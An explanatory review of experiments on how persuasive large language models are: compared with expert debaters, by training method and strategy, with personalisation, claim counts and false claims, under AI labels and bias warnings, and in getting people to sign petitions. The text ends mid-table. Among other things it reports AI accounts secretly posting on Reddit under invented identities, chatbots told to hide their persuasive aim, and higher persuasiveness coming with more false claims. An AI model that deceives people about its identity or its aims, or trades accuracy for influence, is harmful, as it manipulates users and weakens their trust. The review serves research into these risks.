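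The restricted comparison is a better test of whether AI has a deeper skill at persuasion, such as finding the argument that will move a particular person. If it had this skill, it should have beaten the debaters with messages of equal length, but it didn't. AI's lead in the unrestricted comparison is therefore poor evidence that LLMs understand people better than expert debaters do.

The main contest also handicapped the humans in ways a real campaign would not. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Campaign staff could paste in paragraphs they had prepared and checked beforehand, which nobody in these experiments could do. A team of debaters with a good library of such answers might close much of the gap, because they would not have to compose every sentence during the conversation.

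If the AI's lead comes from producing more words, it should be smaller on the telephone or in a video call. A reader can skim a 294-word message that appears all at once, but saying it aloud would take about two minutes at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. Voice might also help human persuaders through tone and rapport, or it might help the AI. The experiments with expert persuaders used only text, so they can't show how voice would change the AI's lead.

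### Persuaders and audiences outside the experiments

The debaters and canvassers are not the most persuasive people in every setting. The experiments did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, whose work often depends on reading a person's mood, making an offer or building a relationship over several meetings. Competitive debaters, by contrast, train to win over judges who have to listen to the whole speech.

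Every conversation was also between strangers. Much ordinary persuasion happens between friends or relatives, or between doctors and patients, and people may accept a short message from someone they trust more readily than a long one from a stranger. Testing this would require comparing the AI with a participant's own friend or doctor, which would be much harder to arrange than matching strangers on a website.

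The participants were paid volunteers on Prolific who had agreed to have a conversation, and many took part several times. Repeated participation does not explain the AI's lead, because it also held in their first session. The lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by traits such as age and politics. But the sample did not include people who would refuse such a conversation or leave after the first long message.

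On r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit, users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that in OpenAI's tests, paid raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, its accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98 percent of users. The second result is not a controlled comparison, since ordinary users reply for fun and nobody assigned them at random to the same posts. The AI's accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so their success may be due to invented experience as much as to better arguments.

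Linch estimates that AI is somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and capturing mass attention. This is lower than the contests with experts suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world so far. The contests also test a narrower ability. An LLM can be better than a champion debater at changing a stranger's opinion during 14 minutes of text chat and still be worse than a good salesperson at getting the stranger to start the conversation.

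## What makes a language model persuasive?

LLMs have been most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims. In the largest experiments so far, the right instructions or post-training could increase a model's persuasiveness more than making it ten times larger, and far more than giving it facts about the person it was talking to. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

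### Model size

Most of this evidence comes from the three British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Commercial models differ in post-training as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore took ten openly available models of very different sizes and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations that were not meant to persuade. They measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training.

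Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.8 points to the persuasive effect on the 100-point opinion scale. In the first experiment, the smallest model moved opinion by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7.

It was a poor guide to how commercial models compared with each other. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although outside estimates put the computation behind each of those at more than five times as much. It was also about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe differed only in its post-training. Across all models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points on average, so gaining 3.5 points through size alone would take:

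3.5 / 1.59 ≈ 2.2 tenfold increases, or about 160 times the computation

OpenAI's post-training methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate good examples. They picked about 9,000 earlier conversations that had changed opinions more than the participants' starting views and backgrounds would predict. Training on these conversations increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

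The second method, reward modelling, worked better. It uses a separate scoring model to choose what the chatbot sends:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 earlier persuasive conversations and the opinions participants held afterwards.
2. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, the second turn and so on, to produce many unfinished conversations.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from an unfinished conversation how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. They also had it predict other things, such as the participant's next message, so that it would learn general patterns instead of memorising the examples.
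4. In each new conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies to every message from the participant, or 20 in the third experiment.
5. The scoring model rated all the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The table shows the persuasive effect in points. The researchers could not fine-tune the commercial models in the same way, so they tested only reward modelling on them.

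| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward modelling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (large) | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

The study's headline figure, that post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, comes from the small Llama model. For commercial models, the average gain across two experiments was 0.63 points, or about 6 percent. The gain may be smaller because commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the scoring model less variety to choose from.

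Hackenburg and colleagues report that reward modelling made the small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots. However, the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that someone could run the whole system on a laptop.

Reward modelling might also achieve more than it did here. All the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same persuasive strategy, so the scoring model could not switch to a better one.

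### Persuasive strategies

The table shows how the eight strategies compared in the third experiment, which used only commercial models. The last column compares each strategy with the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Instruction to the model | Factual claims per conversation | Difference in effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Provide facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Use any mix of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
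| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Across all three experiments, instructing models to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect by 27 percent, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The two weakest strategies rely more on psychology than on evidence. They may work better for human persuaders, because people may doubt that a chatbot cares about their views. The ranking applies only to opinions, since different strategies seem to work best for getting people to act.

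Conversation also made the model more persuasive, at least at first. Participants who read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o shifted their opinions by 6.1 points, and those who talked with it shifted by about 2.9 points more. A month later, the remaining effects were nearly the same, at 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation.

### Does it help to know the person?

Many people expect an LLM to be most dangerous when it has information about the person it is talking to. This worry grew because of widely publicised claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to tailor political messages in 2016, a practice known as microtargeting.

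Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the system prompt included the participant's first opinion rating and their written reasons for it. In the other two, they fine-tuned the chatbot or trained the scoring model on conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and each method added less than one point.

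A chatbot without this information could still learn about participants from what they wrote. The experiments therefore measured how much it helps to know things about a person in advance, which is separate from the benefit of responding to what the person says.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to their background and beliefs. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds. The researchers had predicted that the tailored message would persuade people more than the generic one, and that both kinds of conversation would persuade them more than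 either message. Instead, the generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument were about equally persuasive, and encouraging people to find their own reasons was often the least persuasive. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points.

The two studies are compatible on personalisation. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43. If the spread in opinions that first ratings cannot explain is 15 points, an experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting such a gain would need:

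people in each group = 2 × (2.8 × 15 / 0.43)² ≈ 19,000

Few experiments are that large, which helps explain why earlier studies disagree. Argyle and colleagues note that Hackenburg and Margetts found little gain from tailoring LLM messages, while other researchers found significant benefits. In one of the positive studies, Matz and colleagues (2024) matched ChatGPT's messages to people's personality or political ideology. Participants found the tailored messages more persuasive, and the messages had more influence on what they were willing to pay or donate. The study also covered consumer marketing and health, so tailoring may help more with a choice of product than with a political opinion. Salvi and colleagues also claimed a benefit from tailoring in the debates with GPT-4, but they have since withdrawn that claim.

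Personalising a chatbot did not make people feel closer to it in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's received neither. Participants noticed the personalisation, but closeness grew by about the same amount in all three groups.

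After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with a profile), though the difference later narrowed. Knowledge of the person can't explain the initial difference for the memory group, because the chatbot had no stored information about them on the first day. Its instructions on how to personalise replies may have put people off.

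At the end of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues showed participants an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some plausible and some impossible. The groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted slightly more plausible ones than the group without personalisation (d = 0.17), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be a false positive. The rate at which people disclosed personal information also grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, which would give a persuader more information to use later.

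The experiments give little support to the idea that LLMs persuade mainly by tailoring their arguments to each person. However, five days of relationship advice is a weak test of what a chatbot could do with years of private conversations. The experiments also tested only what a model says to a given person. A campaign could use personal data to decide whom to contact, which might help it more than tailoring the argument.

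### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that LLMs persuade mainly by supplying information. They measured the amount of information by claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader makes in a conversation. "Bus use rose by a fifth after fares ended" would count as a claim, while "free buses would make the town friendlier" would not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts for 198 messages correlated strongly with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

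Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77, but because there were only eight strategies, the uncertainty interval was very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across every combination of model, training, strategy and personalisation, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness that these factors could explain, and 75 percent among commercial models.

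Some results fit this account poorly. In the third experiment, models instructed to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as models given the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. Reward modelling added 2.32 points to the Llama models' effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. The scoring model must have been selecting for something else as well, unless each claim adds much more to the effect when there are few of them.

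*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides further evidence from contests with expert persuaders. It compares the average number of claims with the persuasive effect in 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant.

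This correlation does not show what caused the differences, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. The AI also wrote faster and at greater length than people, and the debaters had more training than the laypeople. These differences, or anything else that increases with the number of claims, could produce the same pattern. Averaging also hides the variation between conversations, so the 13 averages can correlate strongly with the number of claims even if that number poorly predicts the result of any one conversation. Only four of the 13 conditions were groups of humans, which is very few for judging whether the pattern holds among people.

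Limiting the AI to human speed and message length comes closer to a causal test of the claim-density account. The limited AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of its argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by 6 to 7. These results fit the account, but the limit also reduced everything else in the messages, including explanations and examples.

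The coached debaters seem at first to contradict the account, because they made 54 percent more claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. But the AI's results suggest that they should have gained only a little:

expected gain = 4.2 × ln(1.54) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 1.6 points

Given its margin of error, the measured gain of 1.0 point is consistent with this prediction.

The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed AI is harder to explain. The debaters made 54 percent more claims after coaching, an increase of 1.6, which implies that they still made only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have chosen better claims or made up the difference in some other way.

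If the number of claims does matter, the study leaves three explanations open:

- Each claim may change a person's opinion a little.
- A larger number may raise the chance that one claim is an argument the person is receptive to.
- People may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The small benefit of personalisation counts somewhat against the second explanation. If success depended on finding the right argument for each person, knowing more about the person should help. But age, party and stated reasons may be a poor guide to which argument will work. If the third explanation is right, even weak or irrelevant claims should persuade. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the number and relevance of claims while keeping message length and speed constant.

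Newer models may make more claims without any special training. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but this was not a controlled comparison. The older figure is also an average across all the strategies, including those that produced few facts.

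### Do false claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of the professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). About 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. That standard is lenient, because a claim scoring 55 may still be misleading.

Accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose:

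| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models: reward modelling | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: fine-tuning on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Instructions to provide facts also made the model less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time with these instructions and 78 percent of the time with the others. This may be because a model runs out of accurate facts when it is asked for more and more of them.

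The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training, strategy and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it expected to be most persuasive, based on data from other conversations. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent. Because they also contained four times as many claims, the number of false ones rose much more steeply:

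average conversation: 5.6 claims × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 false claims

most persuasive conversations: 22.5 claims × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 false claims

These figures could mean that false claims are especially persuasive, or only that models make more errors when they produce more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the large Llama model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to provide facts (−0.73 points, not significant). But the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. There is stronger evidence across all the experimental conditions, where those with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

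False claims do not seem to be less persuasive than true ones. In the contests with expert persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained less of the variation between the 13 conditions (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims did. The evidence so far suggests that models make more false claims when they make more claims overall, and that being false does not itself make a claim more persuasive.

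Participants rarely seemed to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A persuader who cares only about winning therefore has little reason to check facts, at least in a single conversation with a stranger.

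A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among the models with identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. The scoring model in these experiments selected replies only for their expected effect on opinion. A developer could have a second model discard candidates with false claims before choosing the most persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test how much less persuasive the replies would then be.

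## Does it matter whether people know they are talking to a machine, or think it biased?

Telling people that an argument comes from an AI usually does little to make it less persuasive. In recent experiments, telling them that the AI was biased against their political party reduced the argument's effect by about a quarter, and warning them that AI models can be instructed to manipulate people reduced it by as much as half. But no experiment has yet shown that such messages protect people from misleading arguments without also making them resist accurate ones.

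Users can learn from a label that a chatbot is a machine, from a claim of bias that it leans toward one side in politics, and from a warning that someone may have instructed it to change people's minds. Someone who knows only that a chatbot is a machine may still think it neutral, and may never suspect that anyone has told it what to argue.

### Labels on written arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

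Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made little difference. The rise was 0.1 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point smaller than with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Even at the lower end of the first interval, the AI label would remove only about 18 percent of a message's effect (1.7 / 9.7). Of those who saw the AI label, 95 percent believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result. Among older participants, however, messages with the AI label were less persuasive than messages with the human label.

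Earlier research had suggested that labels would matter more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several studies in which people rated text lower if they thought an AI had written it. But a reader can rate a message as weak and still be persuaded by it, so ratings are a poor substitute for measuring opinions before and after people read the message.

Labels also seem to matter more for headlines than for policy messages. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. When a headline was labeled as AI-generated, people thought it less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false. Gallegos and colleagues found neither effect with their policy messages. A headline makes a claim without giving reasons,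 so readers have little to judge it by except its source. The label's wording may also have mattered, because Gallegos and colleagues described their AI as an expert.

### Conversations with a supposed human

A label might have more influence in a conversation, where people respond to a partner as well as to a text. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. The researchers described the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a human-like style.

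Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the description nor the style made a significant difference to these drops, although participants used a slightly narrower vocabulary with the supposed AI.

The word "expert" only implied a human. In comments afterwards, 45 percent of the expert group clearly described a person, while 21 percent suspected an AI. The result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5 percent against 42.7 percent), but the result also held when they assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

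Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method and did find a difference. Their final sample was 554 people with negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines. Some discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers presented either as an AI or as a human, such as a communication student or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted about the fire service. Belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 points with the human label, compared with the control group. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine.

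That 5.9-point gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182 in the human-label group, and the AI-label group had no matching exclusion. If those 87 people had changed their beliefs only as much as the AI-label group did, the gap would have been:

5.9 × 182 / (182 + 87) ≈ 4.0 points

Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which may explain why they were more open to persuasion when they thought they were talking to a person. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may have rated their partner more favorably as a result.

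Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health, which is personal, and that people have grown warier of AI since the earlier study. The supposed human was also a student in one experiment and an expert in the other, and people may feel less defensive with a student than with an expert who has come to correct them. Because the experiments differed in all these ways, we cannot tell from them which explanation is right. In both, people who knew they were talking to an AI still changed their minds.

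### Why comfort depends more on its source

Labels have a more consistent effect on emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation they were facing and received a reply. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human-written ones, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as coming from an AI.

Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* that people considered replies more empathic and supportive when the researchers attributed them to a human. Differences in wording could not explain this, because AI wrote all the replies. Participants who believed that an AI had helped the supposed human also found the reply less empathic. Some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a human reply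 than get an immediate one from a chatbot, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

People sometimes rate AI replies higher than human ones even when they know which are which. In four experiments with 556 people, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew who had written each. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose repeatedly between replies from a human and from an AI. Participants chose the human more often, but gave the AI's replies higher ratings when they chose the AI.

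Knowing that support comes from an AI can even help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of minor hurts, such as a rude remark, with 3,341 people. Participants feared judgement less when the support came from an AI, and this improved how they felt. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so its support exceeded their expectations more than a human's did.

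One possible reason an AI label reduces the value of comfort more than the force of an argument is that people can often judge an argument without trusting whoever makes it. If true, "Bus use rose by a fifth after fares ended" is equally good evidence whether a person or a machine writes it. But "I know how much that hurts" is partly a claim about the writer, and many people doubt that an AI can feel anything.

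Several results fit this explanation. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) if they thought it came from an AI, but no harder to understand. Patients usually cannot check medical advice themselves, so, like readers of a headline, they have to rely on its source. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also fits, because it attributes the AI's lead over debaters to the amount of information it supplied, which a label does not change.

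The COVID-19 experiment counts against the explanation, because the label made a conversation meant to correct a belief less effective. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by randomising both the label and the type of message, factual or emotional, and then measuring changes of opinion.

### Believing that the chatbot is biased

Politicians in the United States increasingly accuse AI models of political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how such accusations affect a model's ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, then argued for the economists'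 view over three rounds of conversation.

Before the conversation, each participant saw one of three messages or none. Republicans in the two party-bias groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The strongest message added true facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. For example, Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The table shows how far agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

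| Message before the conversation | Average fall | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI may be biased despite its designers' efforts | About 1.17 | Not significant |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The strongest message also made people less likely to change their minds completely. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34.4 percent abandoned it after an ordinary conversation, compared with 22.1 percent after that message. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly.

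People who read the strongest message stayed engaged. They wrote more and argued back more than the control group, which suggests they were defending their side against an opponent. Their trust in AI chatbots in general also fell slightly (d = −0.10).

These experiments concern what people believe about a chatbot's politics, but a chatbot that really is biased can still influence people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, participants became more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched the bias of the model they used.

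### Warning people about persuasion

According to persuasion knowledge theory, people resist more when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, applied this idea to chatbots with a short written warning that LLMs sometimes make honest mistakes but "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may present only one side of an issue.

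In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome score combined their answers to four opinion questions with their choice of which of two organisations should receive $100. A warning about the chatbot reduced the shift in this score by 1.8 points out of 100 (95% interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, but the result was borderline (−0.04 to 6.5). A third group received the warning and was also told which side the chatbot would argue. Their shift was 3.5 points smaller than the control group's, so the extra information made little difference.

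Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent (37 to 60 percent), but the figure depends on how the results are combined. Pooled in points, the reduction was 2.1, while people who saw no warning shifted by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction would be closer to a quarter. That ratio is rough because the two averages weight the results differently, but it is a reason not to treat "half" as precise.

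Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because the warning made them reluctant to admit that a machine had influenced them. The studies measured opinions only right after the conversation, so they cannot show how long the protection lasts.

The general notice about bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had almost no effect. The data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 17 percent, but not with one of half. The wording may explain why this result differed from Orchinik and Rand's. DiGiuseppe and Robison described bias as a flaw that remained despite the designers' efforts, and called AI systems "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Orchinik and Rand told people that a model might be trying to manipulate them. People may dismiss a reminder that machines make mistakes but become defensive when they suspect manipulation. The two experiments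 also covered different topics, so testing this explanation would require comparing both messages on the same topic.

Teaching people how the models work may also help them resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of an LLM in training, and AI persuaded them less afterwards. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but neither those scores nor their trust in AI explained the drop in persuasion.

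### Accurate and misleading arguments

A message that makes people resist every argument protects them from false claims at the cost of true ones. Suppose that eight of a person's ten conversations with chatbots each move a belief 10 points toward the truth, and two each move it 10 points away:

without a warning: 8 × 10 − 2 × 10 = 60 points toward the truth

with a warning that halves every effect: 8 × 5 − 2 × 5 = 30 points

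The warning would leave this person worse informed. It would help only if misleading conversations outweighed accurate ones, or if people resisted the misleading ones more.

There is already evidence that AI labels and claims of bias can make people less receptive to accurate information. The claims of party bias made a chatbot less persuasive even though it was instructed to be truthful and was correcting mistaken beliefs. The AI label weakened arguments against conspiracy theories in the COVID-19 experiment, and the label on headlines reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

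It is unknown whether the warning about manipulation made people resist misleading persuasion more than accurate persuasion, because Orchinik and Rand did not compare the two. They chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning did not make people suspicious of AI in general. But people whose overall trust is unchanged can still dismiss a good argument in the conversation that follows. Participants in other persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims, so a warning alone may not help people tell which arguments to resist.

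### What a disclosure rule can achieve

The European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 contained similar requirements, according to Gallegos and colleagues. How much such a rule would reduce persuasion depends on what people would otherwise believe. The best evidence suggests that labelling an otherwise unlabelled message barely changes how persuasive it is. Requiring a chatbot to identify itself when it would otherwise be presented as human might make it less persuasive, as in the COVID-19 experiment, or might not, as in the study by Boissin and colleagues.

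An AI label also doesn't show what the operator wants. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people knew they were using an AI assistant but not that it had instructions to argue against their view. A rule could instead require operators to disclose when they have instructed a chatbot to persuade. Such a notice would be more like the warnings that worked, though people who see it every day may stop reading it.

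Rules that make chatbots identify themselves are easier to defend as a way to inform people than as protection against persuasion. Someone who wants sympathy from a person, or would rather confide in a machine, needs to know which one is replying.

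## Does a changed opinion lead to action?

Chatbots can get people to act as well as change their opinions, but the best methods for changing opinions may not be the best for prompting action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that a short conversation with a chatbot made people considerably more likely to sign a real petition. Supplying facts about the issue, one of the most effective ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures.

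### Why opinions and actions can differ

An opinion rating is easy to collect but a weak measure of behaviour. Moving a slider from 50 to 60 takes almost no effort and commits participants to nothing, and they usually give their rating within minutes of hearing the arguments. Signing a petition often means handing over a name and email address, and donating means giving up money. Someone may sincerely come to agree with a cause and still decide that acting on it isn't worth the trouble.

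People can also act without changing their opinion, since many support causes they have never done anything about. Suppose 100 people can sign a petition to protect trees. Fifty already support it, but only 20 of them would sign unprompted. One chatbot moves the other 50 from opposition to mild support, but none of them signs. Another chatbot changes nobody's opinion but gets 15 more supporters to sign. The first chatbot would do better in an experiment that measured opinions, and the second in one that counted signatures.

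The effects on belief and action differed in another way in the experiments where LLMs increased belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a later version of that study, reports that LLMs arguing against a theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while LLMs arguing for it had little effect. People may therefore come to believe a theory more without becoming readier to spread it, though mock posts don't measure what people would actually publish.

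### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran one study with 8,000 British adults in September 2025 and another with 9,950 in March 2026. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight petitions run by real organisations, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Most then talked with an LLM instructed to persuade them to sign and not to reveal that aim. The control group talked with an LLM about a neutral subject, such as recycling or antibiotics. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

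Afterwards, participants could open the petition and sign it, which required giving their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The table compares people who had the persuasive conversation with the control group.

| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
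| Share of a bonus given to the organisation | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks made to raise money for it, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |
| Left the money with it instead of switching to another charity | +11.3 pp | not measured |
| Chose it to receive a 25p donation | not measured | +6.1 pp |

The clicking task tested whether people would do something tedious for the cause. Each click earned the organisation 3 pence, so the additional clicks were worth about 7 pence per person. The increase in clicks is the weakest of the results, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

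About 21 percent of people signed without persuasion and about 40 percent after talking with the AI, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, figures that fit the second study. Signing therefore nearly doubled, although support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD. On the same kind of scale, the increase in signing was about three times as large:

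0.197 / √(0.21 × 0.79) ≈ 0.48 SD

The effect on signing comes from the AI's request to sign and the time people spent thinking about the cause, as well as from the arguments. People in the control group read about the petition when they rated it, but then spent several minutes on something else. A third group that received only a plain request would show how much the request alone increases signing.

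Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions. The AI's effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of in-person canvassing and direct messages. The comparison is only a rough guide because those experiments differed greatly in their petitions and participants.

### Which strategies produced signatures

The second study compared eight sets of instructions, with about 1,000 people for each.

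| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
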